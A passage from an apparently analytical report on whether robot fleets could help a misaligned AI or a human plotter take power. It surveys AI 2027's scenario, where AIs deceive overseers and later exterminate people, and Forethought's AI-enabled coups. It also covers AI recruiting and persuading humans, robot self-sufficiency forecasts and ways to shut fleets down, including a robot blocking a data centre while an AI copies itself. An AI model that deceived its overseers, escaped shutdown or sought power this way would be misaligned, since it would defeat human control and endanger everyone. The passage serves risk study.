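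Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 of the site's listings in February 2026. About a third had been posted through software channels rather than the ordinary web page, but a person could have been behind any of them. Requesters had marked 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of those showed no hired worker.

In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) studied 779 listings from the end of May, all but one from RentAHuman. Nearly half asked for physical action. Only 72 were labeled as coming from an agent or bot, and requesters had cancelled more than half of all 779 listings. Two rival sites had almost no listings. AI agents were therefore hiring few people, if any, through these markets in the first half of 2026.

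Mehta and Deshkumar counted 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing, although the median payment was only $25. At that rate, one Unitree G1 costs as much as 540 tasks. Applicants could not reliably tell whether an AI was hiring them, because the site labelled almost every requester as human, including those that used software channels. An AI could also check much of the work remotely, since 37 per cent of the listings in YeckehZaare's study asked for photographs as proof.

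### Persuading people

An AI might also persuade people to help without paying them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Participants had a text conversation with one or the other, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

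About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new chance to donate and detected no effect from either kind of conversation. That might not matter to an AI that needed people to do one thing quickly, but it would have to keep persuading them if it needed loyal allies for years.

The same researchers found that the AI was better at political persuasion than elite debaters, apparently because it could make many more factual claims in each conversation. When it had to write short messages at human speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching, but an AI can hold thousands of conversations at once.

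Giving a few pence to a well-known charity is a small and legal act, and the participants had already agreed to take part in a study. Renting a warehouse for a stranger or breaking into a building is much more to ask. The man who allegedly went to Miami International Airport on a chatbot's instructions shows that some people might go further, but that was one man after a long exchange. The evidence so far supports the idea that AI could get many people to do small, innocent-looking things, but it is much weaker on whether AI could recruit people for serious crimes.

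### Using other machines

Humanoids are also a small part of the machinery an AI might use. The world's factories have more than four million industrial robots, about 80 times the number of working humanoids. Karnofsky expects AIs to operate large numbers of cars, and perhaps military drones and aircraft, because people will find it profitable or useful to let them.

Most of these machines do one kind of job, and an industrial robot arm needs a person or another machine to bring it parts. But an AI with money could benefit from the arm without taking it over. It could order components from several factories, sign the contracts digitally and pay by bank transfer, and each supplier would see only its own part of the product. Buying from companies that already have the equipment would usually be easier than running a stolen fleet of humanoids.

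Existing machines can't do the varied jobs that fall between their own tasks, such as unpacking a delivery, connecting a cable or clearing a jam. People do most of these jobs now. A capable humanoid could do them too, so its main value to an AI would be replacing those people.

### What would robots add?

People can refuse to help, demand an explanation or go to the police, and the chance that someone will do so grows with the number of people involved. Suppose each person who understands a plan has a 1-in-200 chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 20 helpers, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10 per cent. With 500 it is 92 per cent, and with 1,000 it is 99 per cent.

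An AI could reduce this risk by dividing the work. One person might rent a room, another deliver a computer and a third connect it, without any of them having a reason to be suspicious. This would be much harder if a task revealed its purpose, such as assembling weapons or keeping the police out of a building. It would also be harder if the same people had to work together for months, because they could compare what they knew. Robots would be most useful for these kinds of work.

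An AI could also act faster through robots than through people. To do something in 1,000 buildings at the same minute, it would have to recruit and brief 1,000 people in advance, or send one command to robots that were already there.

But a civilian fleet would have witnesses too. If 500 households each own a robot, up to 500 owners may notice their robot leaving the house. An AI could use robots to avoid witnesses only in places that it or an ally controlled, or where nobody was present, such as an automated warehouse at night. The robots would also send video and other records to their maker's servers, and these records could expose the plan unless the AI controlled the servers.

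Robots also don't always obey. Google DeepMind's planner, for example, has refused requests. Such refusals would offer little protection against an AI that controlled the robots' software updates, because it could replace the planner. They would be more of an obstacle to an AI that could only send requests through an owner's account.

### The robot build-up in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, describes how an AI could get a robot workforce by persuading people to build it. In the "race" ending, one of two, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its model, Agent-4, is working against it, but carries on because a Chinese rival is close behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

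In late 2027, Agent-5 wins the trust of the company and the government by giving excellent advice and controlling what evidence its overseers see. It could attempt an open coup, but it waits because people could probably still "pull the plug".

In the scenario AI 2027, an AI called Agent-5 convinces the American military in 2028 that China is using AI to develop terrifying new weapons. China's leading AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and officials waive most regulations. Investors provide trillions of dollars. People do much of the early construction, following Agent-5's instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

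The two countries agree in 2029 to end their arms race and replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which the AIs have secretly designed to serve their own goals. More zones open around the world, and robots take over nearly all production while most people live on generous state payments.

By early 2030, the robot economy has run out of space outside the areas where people live. Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into some of those areas too. In the middle of the year, it kills most people with biological weapons and uses drones to hunt down survivors.

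The robots in this story depend on human cooperation. Governments approve the zones, investors pay for them and workers build them. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The scenario supports Karnofsky's view that an AI could begin by working through people.

Robots matter in the scenario mainly as workers. Biological weapons cause most of the deaths, and the AI does not use them until robots can run the economy. The robots are new machines, built in factories that AI designed. The plan starts by converting existing factories to make robots, but civilian humanoids sold before the takeover play almost no part.

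A million robots a month is about 240 times the average monthly shipments of humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. One month's output would also exceed what IDC expects the industry to ship in all of 2030. These comparisons are loose, because the robots in the scenario come in many forms and superintelligent AIs design them.

Kokotajlo and colleagues base the speed partly on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. They guess that a million superintelligences could convert factories about five times as fast. They also calculate that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and suggest that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself at least as quickly. In the scenario, the zones would double in size in about a year without outside trade, and faster with it.

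The weight calculation is a weak guide to the growth rate, because a car factory assembles steel, chips and other parts from thousands of suppliers. Copying the whole economy would mean copying the mines, chip plants and power stations as well. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that the growth rate is hard to predict.

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note to AI 2027 in November 2025 saying that they don't know when developers will build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The note doesn't change the scenario's robot figures. A delay would not necessarily slow the robot build-up once it began, because an AI that arrived later might have a much larger robot industry to convert.

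### Would unarmed robots make a coup easier?

A person could also use robots to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to enforce their orders, officials to administer the country, and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders "a crucial check on power" throughout history.

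AI systems that obey one leader could remove this check. If an army replaced enough soldiers with autonomous weapons, the leader would no longer need to persuade soldiers to take part. The army would not have to be fully automated, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces did not intervene. Someone could give the weapons a command structure that favours one person, build secret loyalties into them, or hack them. All three methods require an army that already uses autonomous weapons.

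Unarmed civilian robots would do much less to weaken the check that soldiers provide. They could block doorways, watch streets and carry supplies, but they couldn't force armed soldiers or police to obey. An adult could knock over a 35 kg G1. Unarmed crowds have sometimes stopped armies because soldiers refused to fire on them, but soldiers would have far less reason not to shoot robots.

A plotter who used robots for support work would still need to recruit fewer people, but the earlier calculation suggests that a modest reduction would not help much. If robots replaced 500 of 1,000 people, the chance that somebody reported the plan would fall only from 99 to 92 per cent. To lower the chance to 10 per cent, the plotter would have to manage with about 20 people, and robots would have to do most of the fighting as well as the support work.

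If officials refused to cooperate, software could replace most of them without any robots, because they work at desks. Forethought also describes a military coup in which AI advisers tell every officer that the plot already has broad support and has succeeded. The officers decide not to resist, although no machine has threatened them.

Unarmed robots could matter more after a coup. Dock workers, drivers and power-station staff can resist a new ruler by striking, but Forethought warns that strikes might stop working if AI could replace the strikers. AI would need robot bodies to do jobs like these. Today's fleets could not break a national strike, because few humanoids work in factories or warehouses and most projects there are still experiments. A much larger and more reliable fleet could weaken workers' power to resist.

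Unarmed robots could also help make weapons. Forethought imagines a company that owns a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to build thousands of tiny drones, which attack key officials and take control of the capital. Nobody would then have to obtain weapons for a civilian fleet and fit them by hand, an obstacle discussed earlier. But the robots would need to do skilled factory work without much human help, which today's robots cannot do.

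### Force or labour?

Robots can give an AI or a human plotter both force (the power to hurt, stop or frighten people) and labour (such as building, carrying and repairing). The arguments differ in how much they depend on each.

| Argument | Need for force | Need for labour | Role of existing civilian robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | military equipment, in the later stages | people at first, then manufacturing robots | useful but not necessary |
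| AI 2027 | biological weapons and drones | millions of robots | very small |
| Forethought: coup with an army's AI weapons | armed autonomous systems | little | very small |
| Forethought: coup by a robot company | drones that the robots build | skilled factory work | large, if the company's own robots can do the work |
| Forethought: defeating strikes after a coup | little from robots | replacements for strikers | large, if they are reliable enough |

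None of these arguments requires unarmed civilian humanoids to defeat people in a fight. An AI that wanted to kill large numbers of people would have better weapons. Civilian robots could still provide some force in a particular place, for example by blocking the doors of a data centre long enough for an AI to copy itself to another site.

The arguments that give civilian robots a large role depend on robots doing the work of human workers, so they hold only if robots become much more reliable. Today's robots would be poor replacements for a striking electrician or a worker in a weapons factory.

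The need for labour could also affect when an AI tried to take power. An AI that still needed people to build and repair things would have a reason to cooperate with them, whatever its goals, and to encourage them to make more robots. Years of good behaviour during that time would therefore be weak evidence that it was safe.

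## Could robots keep AI running without people?

No robot fleet today could keep AI running if people disappeared, because people still operate and repair the power stations, mines and chip factories that AI depends on. Forecasts of when robots could take over that work range from ten years to fifty or more.

### Why killing everyone today would doom an AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The research group AI Impacts answers that both sides can lose a conflict. Data centres need electricity from a grid whose parts keep breaking, and people make and fit the replacements. The processors that run AI last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the world's most complicated supply chains. Only a few companies work at each step, and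 much of the know-how is in engineers' heads. An AI that killed the people who do this work would lose its electricity and its supply of new processors.

AI Impacts argues that an AI trying to learn all this work first would have to practise to be sure of succeeding, and that people would notice it running a chip factory or a power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. This is less reassuring if companies hand over the work openly, because nobody would raise the alarm about an AI that a chip factory's owner had installed to save money.

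One reader objected that AI Impacts overlooks obvious ways to reduce these difficulties. Stockpiling chips might be one. With no human users to serve, an AI could run on a tenth of the world's processors and store the rest. If stored chips didn't age, the supply would last 50 to 70 years. Electricity would probably fail much sooner, so the AI would need robots that can repair power stations long before it needed robots that can make chips.

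The argument also assumes that the AI cares about its future. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might kill people and itself, though it would have less reason to seek power.

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Turchin agrees that an AI could not rule a world without people unless machines did their work. But Turchin argues that ordinary robots would be enough, without nanotechnology (microscopic machines that build things atom by atom and copy themselves). In the scenario, an AI takes over one country through people it controls, builds a robot economy there, and then attacks everyone else with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones. The humanoids operate machinery designed for people rather than serving as soldiers. Turchin guesses that building this economy might take about a year, and expects chip factories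 to be the hardest part.

Such a build-up would be hard to hide, because the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of today's world economy. Turchin expects other countries to attack if they notice it. One of the few exceptions Turchin suggests is a world where every household already owns a robot, since nobody would find the robots suspicious. But household robots would still be in the wrong places and would need to learn to run mines and factories.

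### What counts as self-sufficient?

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines AI as self-sufficient if the AI systems and their machines could keep making more copies of the AI indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first the AIs might fit more copies onto the same chips by improving their own code. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

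The test depends on both what machines can do and what they already do. If an AI can run power stations but people still run them all, the AI might not be able to build and deploy enough robots to save the grid once those people are gone. Cotra expects little delay between machines being able to do such work and doing it. She thinks AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their work once they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

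Cotra has also proposed weaker versions of the test. In one, AI might need only a limited number of people, who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. They wouldn't need expertise, because the AI would supply it. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and would like researchers to work out who they are and track how the number changes. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to coerce or recruit enough people.

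Machines can do nearly all the work in an industry and still be unable to produce anything without people. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives the example of farming, which would lose most of its output without tractors but all of it without people. She calls an industry's machines adequate once they can produce anything unaided, however slowly. AI and its machines reach parity when removing them would reduce output more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would increase output. A minimally self-sufficient AI would need machines that are at least adequate at every step of making and powering AI.

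### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and is more likely than not to arrive within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They compared their reasons in a 2026 debate (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

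Lee's main reason is that robots usually spread more slowly than people expect. Six years earlier, he had reported on delivery robots that the company Starship was running at a university. The simple boxes on wheels seemed to work well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but they still aren't. He also says that Waymo's cars could handle 99 per cent of situations about ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid that matches a person to 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

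The Starship example is fairly weak evidence. Lee suspects that low profits were part of the problem, and making AI chips is worth far more than delivering food. Waymo is a better comparison, because an AI without people would have to handle the last 1 per cent of situations in every industry it relied on.

Cotra's forecast depends on AI becoming much more intelligent. She expects AI to be adequate at AI research within a couple of years, reach parity a couple of years later, and reach supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. If AI research does not speed up in this way, her ten-year forecast loses much of its support. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he thinks it would lack the bodies.

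Cotra adds that a very advanced AI might skip conventional robots and design tiny machines based on biology, which would avoid many of Lee's objections. But Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that people who predict such technologies rarely work out how hard it would be to develop them, so it is difficult to rule this route out or say how likely it is.

### Hands and repairs

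Lee doubts that today's humanoids can handle objects nearly as well as people. The evidence on dexterity discussed earlier supports him, at least for fine assembly and repair. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, sides with Cotra in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He notes that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Binder also expects robots to have tools mounted directly on their arms, so they won't have to grip a drill made for a human hand.

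These examples show that a skilled mind can do a great deal with crude hands, but not that it can do everything. Many people who use a hook also have a natural hand, and operators used remote manipulators only for selected jobs. Lee thinks that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. But this would have to happen before people disappeared, or the robots would have to operate power stations built for human fingers.

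Lee also worries about breakdowns. He contrasts the human body, which can work for decades and heals small injuries, with a prototype robot that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. Robots could repair each other, but this would take up some of their working time. If every hour of work by a robot required 15 minutes of repair by another robot, the fleet would spend a quarter of its time on repairs. If it required a full hour, the fleet would have no time left for anything else.

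### Chip factories and distant mines

Some of the knowledge behind AI isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

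Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because replacing the experts would be profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. The interviewer, Clara Collier, adds that a shortage of trained staff already makes it hard to build chip factories in the United States. Lee accepts that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks, leaving staff with the unusual problems that are hardest to automate.

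In Lee's thought experiment, the experts disappear without warning, but an AI that waited could learn from them while they were still at work. Workers who wore cameras and took instructions from an AI, as in Cotra's weaker scenario, would create a detailed record of their work. That record would cover common problems well but might miss a fault that occurs once every ten years. Fixing such a fault by trial and error would be risky if each wrong guess damaged a machine that the AI could not replace.

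AI would also need people in many different places. If it needs a resource from a mine in Chile, Lee says, somebody has to be at that mine to do the jobs that robots can't. People also climb telephone poles and crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables. If the industries behind AI used 50,000 mines, ports, power stations and factories, and robots replaced all but ten people at each, AI would still depend on half a million people around the world. Lee therefore rejects the idea that a few thousand could be enough.

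Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these scattered jobs, much as one language model can now write code and essays and hold a conversation. This is more plausible than designing a special machine for every mine, but it makes self-sufficiency depend on the kind of robot whose future is least certain. Lee expects companies to prefer specialised robots that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and to hire a person for the rest. He says that rapid growth in the number of humanoids, even if they were not very good, would be an early sign that he was wrong.

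Humanoid shipments have since grown very fast. By Lee's test, this slightly supports Cotra's view, because most of the robots entertain people or collect data. Growth in the number of robots that replace workers without constant help would be much stronger evidence.

### How fast could robots build more robots?

If robots could do all the work, their number might grow very quickly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) uses "industrial explosion" to mean rapid growth that begins when robots and factories can build more robots and factories. According to IMD's *Beyond chatbots*, robots already build robots in a "dark factory" owned by the Japanese company FANUC. But an industrial explosion would also need machines to make the parts, generate the power and build the factories.

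Forethought expects AI to begin by directing human workers through phones and other devices. This might double each worker's output. Total output might also triple as companies become better run, and double again as office workers move to manual jobs. Together, these guesses give a one-time increase of about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers and start to multiply. Much later, nanotechnology might make growth even faster.

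Forethought estimates how quickly robots could multiply based on how long one would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would work three times as many hours, and Forethought assumes that good AI would make it twice as productive per hour. It would do about $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would earn that back in about five months (100 ÷ 240 = 0.42 years).

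Five months is too short, because the $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of the factory. Suppose makers normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years. If the fleet had to double in one year, it would need new factories so quickly that each robot would have to bear ten times its usual share. Let *f* be the share of a robot's price that pays for the factory, and *T* the repayment time in years. In thousands of dollars, the robot breaks even when

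240*T* = 100(1 − *f*) + 100*f* × (10/*T*)

*T* is 1.1 years if the factory accounts for a fifth of the price, about a year and a half if it accounts for half, and two years if it accounts for everything. Forethought likewise lengthens its estimate to one to two years. It then shortens the estimate to about a year or less, reasoning that perhaps half the cost of making a robot pays for human thinking that AI could do cheaply.

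The result depends heavily on how much work the robot does. UBTECH's factory humanoids already sell for roughly the price Forethought assumes, but no humanoid is known to do close to $240,000 of work a year. If a robot did only as much work as one average worker, it would take two and a half years to repay $100,000, even before adding the cost of new factories.

Forethought puts more weight on a check based on real factories. In 2022, American manufacturing used 5.4 units of physical capital for every 2.6 units of value it added. If all that value went into new capital, the factories would produce capital equal to their own in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1). If each new machine also started work immediately and helped to make the next, the capital would double in about 17 months, though wear and construction delays would lengthen that time.

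Forethought brings the estimate down to a year or less by assuming that AI would make factories two to four times as productive. That assumption is a judgement about future AI and does not come from the manufacturing data. Forethought also gives two different figures for the initial doubling time, "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. One year is therefore near the fast end of what its analysis supports.

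Binder reaches a similar answer by analyzing the whole economy, including the mines and power stations that a count of car factories leaves out. US government tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables record the equipment and buildings each one holds. Binder uses these tables to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if robots did the work and the economy reinvested everything it made.

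Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds complications one at a time. The economy would double in 1.2 years with factories running around the clock, after allowing for the cost of robots and computing, depleted mines, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays. If people consume part of the output, the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth.

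### From 100,000 robots to 100 million

A fleet of 100,000 robots that doubled every year would reach 6.4 million after six years, 12.8 million after seven and 102 million after ten. The table shows how much the result depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Years to 10 million | Years to 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Forethought, without new factories | 3 | 4 |
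| 1 year | Forethought, after all adjustments | 7 | 10 |
| 2 years | US manufacturing ratio | 13 | 20 |
| 6 years | latest doubling of all the world's robots | 40 | 60 |

Technology might also improve along the way. Forethought expects growth to become twice as fast after every one to five doublings, based on how costs have fallen in other industries. If growth became twice as fast after every three doublings, the fleet would reach 100 million in about five and a half years instead of ten.

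Suppose today's AI depends on the work of 30 million people, and robots had to replace them all. If each robot did as much work as six people, as Forethought assumes, five million robots would be enough, and a fleet that doubled every year would reach that number in under six years. If each robot did the work of one person, it would take 30 million robots and a little over eight years. These totals are only a rough guide, because software could replace some of the workers and robots in one country could not help at a mine in another.

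Starting with a civilian fleet of a million robots instead of 100,000 would shorten the process by only 3.3 doublings, or about three years and four months at one doubling a year. Robot factories and their suppliers would matter at least as much as the robots already in homes and shops.

### What the doubling estimates assume

A robot fleet can keep doubling only if suppliers keep up. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) finds that the tightest limit is the supply of precision gears, which turn the fast spin of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world's whole supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. A fleet that began at 100,000 and doubled yearly would need 800,000 new robots in its fourth year.

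Gear makers can expand, however. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots surged, gear output could grow 10 to 30 times and support 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. That would be enough for the fleet to pass ten million, but not for its tenth year, when it would need 51 million new robots. Their estimate mostly leaves out robots that help build robots, which might raise the limit. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that energy production is the tightest limit with current technology, but warns that robots and chips may be harder to scale up because their supply chains are long.

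Robots also wear out. If each robot built one copy of itself a year and lasted one year, the fleet would never grow. If each lasted two years, the fleet would grow by 62 per cent a year, and if each lasted three, by 84 per cent. Durability, which concerns Lee, therefore affects both whether the fleet can grow and how fast.

The economy as a whole would probably grow more slowly in the first years, because it now makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two more years to double again. But robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, because robots would use only a small share of the economy's resources.

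All these estimates assume that the hardest problem, building AI and robots that can do every necessary job, has been solved, so they can't be used to predict when such robots will exist. A forum user who shared an interview with Binder (Moorhouse, 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder's own series acknowledges that economists who predict slow growth may be right if, as they expect, full automation doesn't happen.

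Binder argues that the economy could grow rapidly even if robots couldn't do a few jobs. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This is a good argument about growth, but it doesn't apply to an AI trying to survive without people. If robots could do everything except repair high-voltage power lines, the economy could boom for years while AI still depended on the people who repaired the lines.

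## Could people stop a fleet that acted against them?

People could probably stop any of today's humanoid fleets within hours. Most of the robots sold so far have short battery lives, lift only a few kilograms and need someone to charge them. A fleet that charged itself and ran its own AI would be harder to stop. And if hospitals or food suppliers relied on the robots, stopping them could do serious harm.

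### Five ways to stop a robot

| Method | Who could use it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | someone near the robot | nobody is close enough, or altered software ignores the signal |
| Maker's remote shutdown | the maker's staff | an attacker controls the channel, or the maker is misusing the fleet |
| Cutting the network | owners and network operators | the robot has its own AI or a second connection |
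| Withholding power and repairs | owners, staff and electricity suppliers | the batteries are full, or the robots can charge themselves |
| Physical force | bystanders, police and soldiers | the robots are too heavy, too scattered or too close to people |

An emergency stop works without the maker's servers, but someone usually has to be near the robot to use it. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* describes a robot dog with a stop button on its rear and a stop command in its app. The dog can travel about a metre on flat ground before it stops, and further on a slope. AgiBot supplies a wireless stop switch with its full-size A2 Ultra humanoid, so a person can stay out of reach of the robot's limbs.

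Humanoids are harder to stop safely than most robots. IEEE (2025) points out that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when still. Cutting the power usually makes a factory arm safe, but Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a humanoid's fall could be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the shutdown.

Humanoids usually respond to a stop command with a fixed manoeuvre. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) notes that they do this without checking whether they can stop safely from their current position. It proposes software that estimates the chance of a safe stop and, if the chance is too low, switches the robot to a mode in which its joints only resist movement.

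If a robot were attacking someone, stopping it would often justify letting it fall, so a switch that physically cuts the power would be the better safeguard. However, Alt and colleagues warn that advanced robots with access to their own hardware could remove their safety devices, possibly including this switch.

The maker's remote shutdown could stop thousands of robots at once, but it relies on the same kind of connection an attacker would want. An attacker who controlled the maker's servers could block the shutdown command or install software that ignored it. Alt and colleagues add that keeping robots permanently connected creates security and privacy risks.

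A channel that could only stop robots would be safer than one that could also steer them, because anyone who stole access to it could halt the fleet but not direct it. Vermeer and colleagues suggest fitting robots with wireless receivers for safe shutdown. A malfunctioning robot's first priority would be to avoid people, its second to avoid critical infrastructure, and its third to reach a safe place to stop. This could prevent accidents, but it would work only if the robot could still recognise people and plan a route.

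Cutting the network might not stop robots with AI on board. AgiBot advertises its X2 humanoid as able to work without remote control. The more expensive X2 Ultra also has a mobile data connection, so switching off a building's wifi would not isolate it. Shutting down the local mobile network might isolate it, but would also disrupt emergency calls and communication between the people dealing with the robots. It would block the maker's shutdown command too, so the maker would have to send it first.

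Refusing to recharge the robots is a slower way to stop them, but today's robots would find it hard to get around. The X2 can charge itself only in a customised Ultra version with a special charging station. A standard X2 comes without hands, which are sold separately, so it couldn't plug itself into its ordinary mains charger. AgiBot's wheeled industrial robot, the G2, can charge itself, according to RBTX's *AGIBOT G2 technical datasheet*. Its owner would have to switch off the charger or block the way to it.

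Refusing to repair the robots would take much longer to stop them. If 1 per cent of the working robots broke down each day and nobody fixed them, half the fleet would still be working after 69 days. Refusing repairs would matter in a long conflict with robots that could charge themselves, but it wouldn't help in an emergency.

Physical force would work well against small robots. An X2 weighs about 35 kg, so an adult could knock it over or shut it in a room. A G2 weighs 185 kg and would be much harder to push over, but stairs should stop it because it runs on wheels. The police would have more trouble with a fleet spread across a city. Suppose the robots are at 200 sites, and 50 police teams each need half an hour per site, including travel. The police would take two hours to deal with them all, about as long as an X2's battery lasts.

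### How much could a fleet do on one charge?

AgiBot's sales can be used to estimate how much work a hijacked fleet could do. These figures are illustrative, and nothing suggests that AgiBot plans to misuse its robots. The company shipped about 5,200 robots in 2025, 9,700 in the first half of 2026 and 4,600 in the third quarter, or roughly 19,500 in all.

Suppose half of these robots are charged and connected, one party takes control of them, and each runs for two hours. They would provide about 19,500 robot-hours of work. If a robot did as much in an hour as a person, that would equal one eight-hour shift by about 2,400 people.

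The two-hour running time is AgiBot's figure for an X2 walking at half a metre a second. The table repeats the calculation for other models, using their published figures and treating the whole fleet as a single model each time. The figure for the A3 Ultra, a new full-size humanoid, comes from AgiBot (2026). The last column is for a maker with a third of the 500,000 robots that Smart Analytics Global expects the whole industry to ship in 2030.

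| Model | Hours per charge | Eight-hour shifts from AgiBot's fleet | Eight-hour shifts from a fleet of 167,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 Ultra | 1.5 | 1,800 | 15,600 |
| X2 | 2 | 2,400 | 20,800 |
| G2 | 4 | 4,900 | 41,700 |
| A3 Ultra | up to 8 | 9,800 | 83,300 |

About 28 per cent of AgiBot's first 5,000 robots had a moving base instead of legs, according to Robotics Press. If that share still holds, and the robots with a moving base run as long as a G2 and the rest as long as an X2, the average running time is just under 2.6 hours. The fleet would then provide about 25,000 robot-hours, or 3,100 shifts.

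Robots may not reach the longest running times when they are working hard. An A2 Ultra can stand for three hours on one charge but walk for only about half as long, and the A3 Ultra's eight-hour figure combines different kinds of operation. Newer models do seem to last longer. AgiBot claims that the basic A3 runs for ten hours and that its battery can be changed in ten seconds.

Treating a robot as equal to a person overstates what the robot can do. An X2's arm can hold at most 1 kg across its full range of motion, or 3 kg in certain positions. Thousands of them could block doors or film people, but they couldn't do a shift of ordinary warehouse work.

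### What the estimate leaves out

The robots may be in places where they can do little damage. By the end of 2026, Chimelong's amusement parks may have close to 1,000 of them, about a twentieth of the fleet. Those robots could frighten or injure visitors, but they would have to leave the parks to do anything else, and many people would see them go.

The estimate also gives every robot-hour the same weight. Ten robots in a power station's control room would add only 20 robot-hours, about 0.1 per cent of the total, however much harm they did.

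Surprise would help the attacker only briefly. At the start, 9,750 robots could act in the same minute, before their owners understood what was happening. If people then stopped half of the remaining robots every 15 minutes, the average robot would run for about 22 minutes, and the total would fall to about 3,500 robot-hours, or 440 shifts. Eight-hour batteries would hardly change this total, because people would stop almost all the robots within two hours. A fast response by people nearby can therefore matter more than battery life.

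Recharging would matter most if people couldn't reach the robots. An X2 charges in at most an hour and a half, so it could work for nearly 14 hours a day with constant access to a charger. Half of AgiBot's fleet could then do about 16,700 shifts a day, seven times as many as on a single charge. An AI would therefore gain a lot from a locked building with its own power supply and robots that could charge themselves.

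### Are robots harder to shut down than software?

Alt and colleagues argue that robots are harder to shut down than software because they are scattered and can move. A company can stop an AI model on its own servers, return to an earlier version or limit how many requests it handles. To stop robots, it may have to send people to each site, which limits how quickly it can act.

Today's robots are few, fragile and dependent on people. The world's roughly 50,000 working humanoids come from many makers, so no single failure is likely to turn them all against people. Most also have owners or staff nearby who can switch them off or refuse to charge them. Their dispersal would also hinder an attacker, because a robot in one city can't help a robot in another.

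Robots are also easier to find than software, which can copy itself to another computer in minutes and may leave little trace. A humanoid is hard to hide in a busy building, and making another one takes a factory. But if an AI controlled the fleet from outside, it could try again with other machines after the robots were switched off, so people would also have to find and shut down the software.

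Alt and colleagues are mainly concerned with robots more advanced than today's. Their argument would be much stronger if robots could recharge and repair each other in buildings with no human staff. A larger fleet would take longer to shut down, but 167,000 robots, each with an owner within reach of a stop button, might still be easier to stop than 1,000 in a sealed, automated factory.

### How officials responded in RAND's exercises

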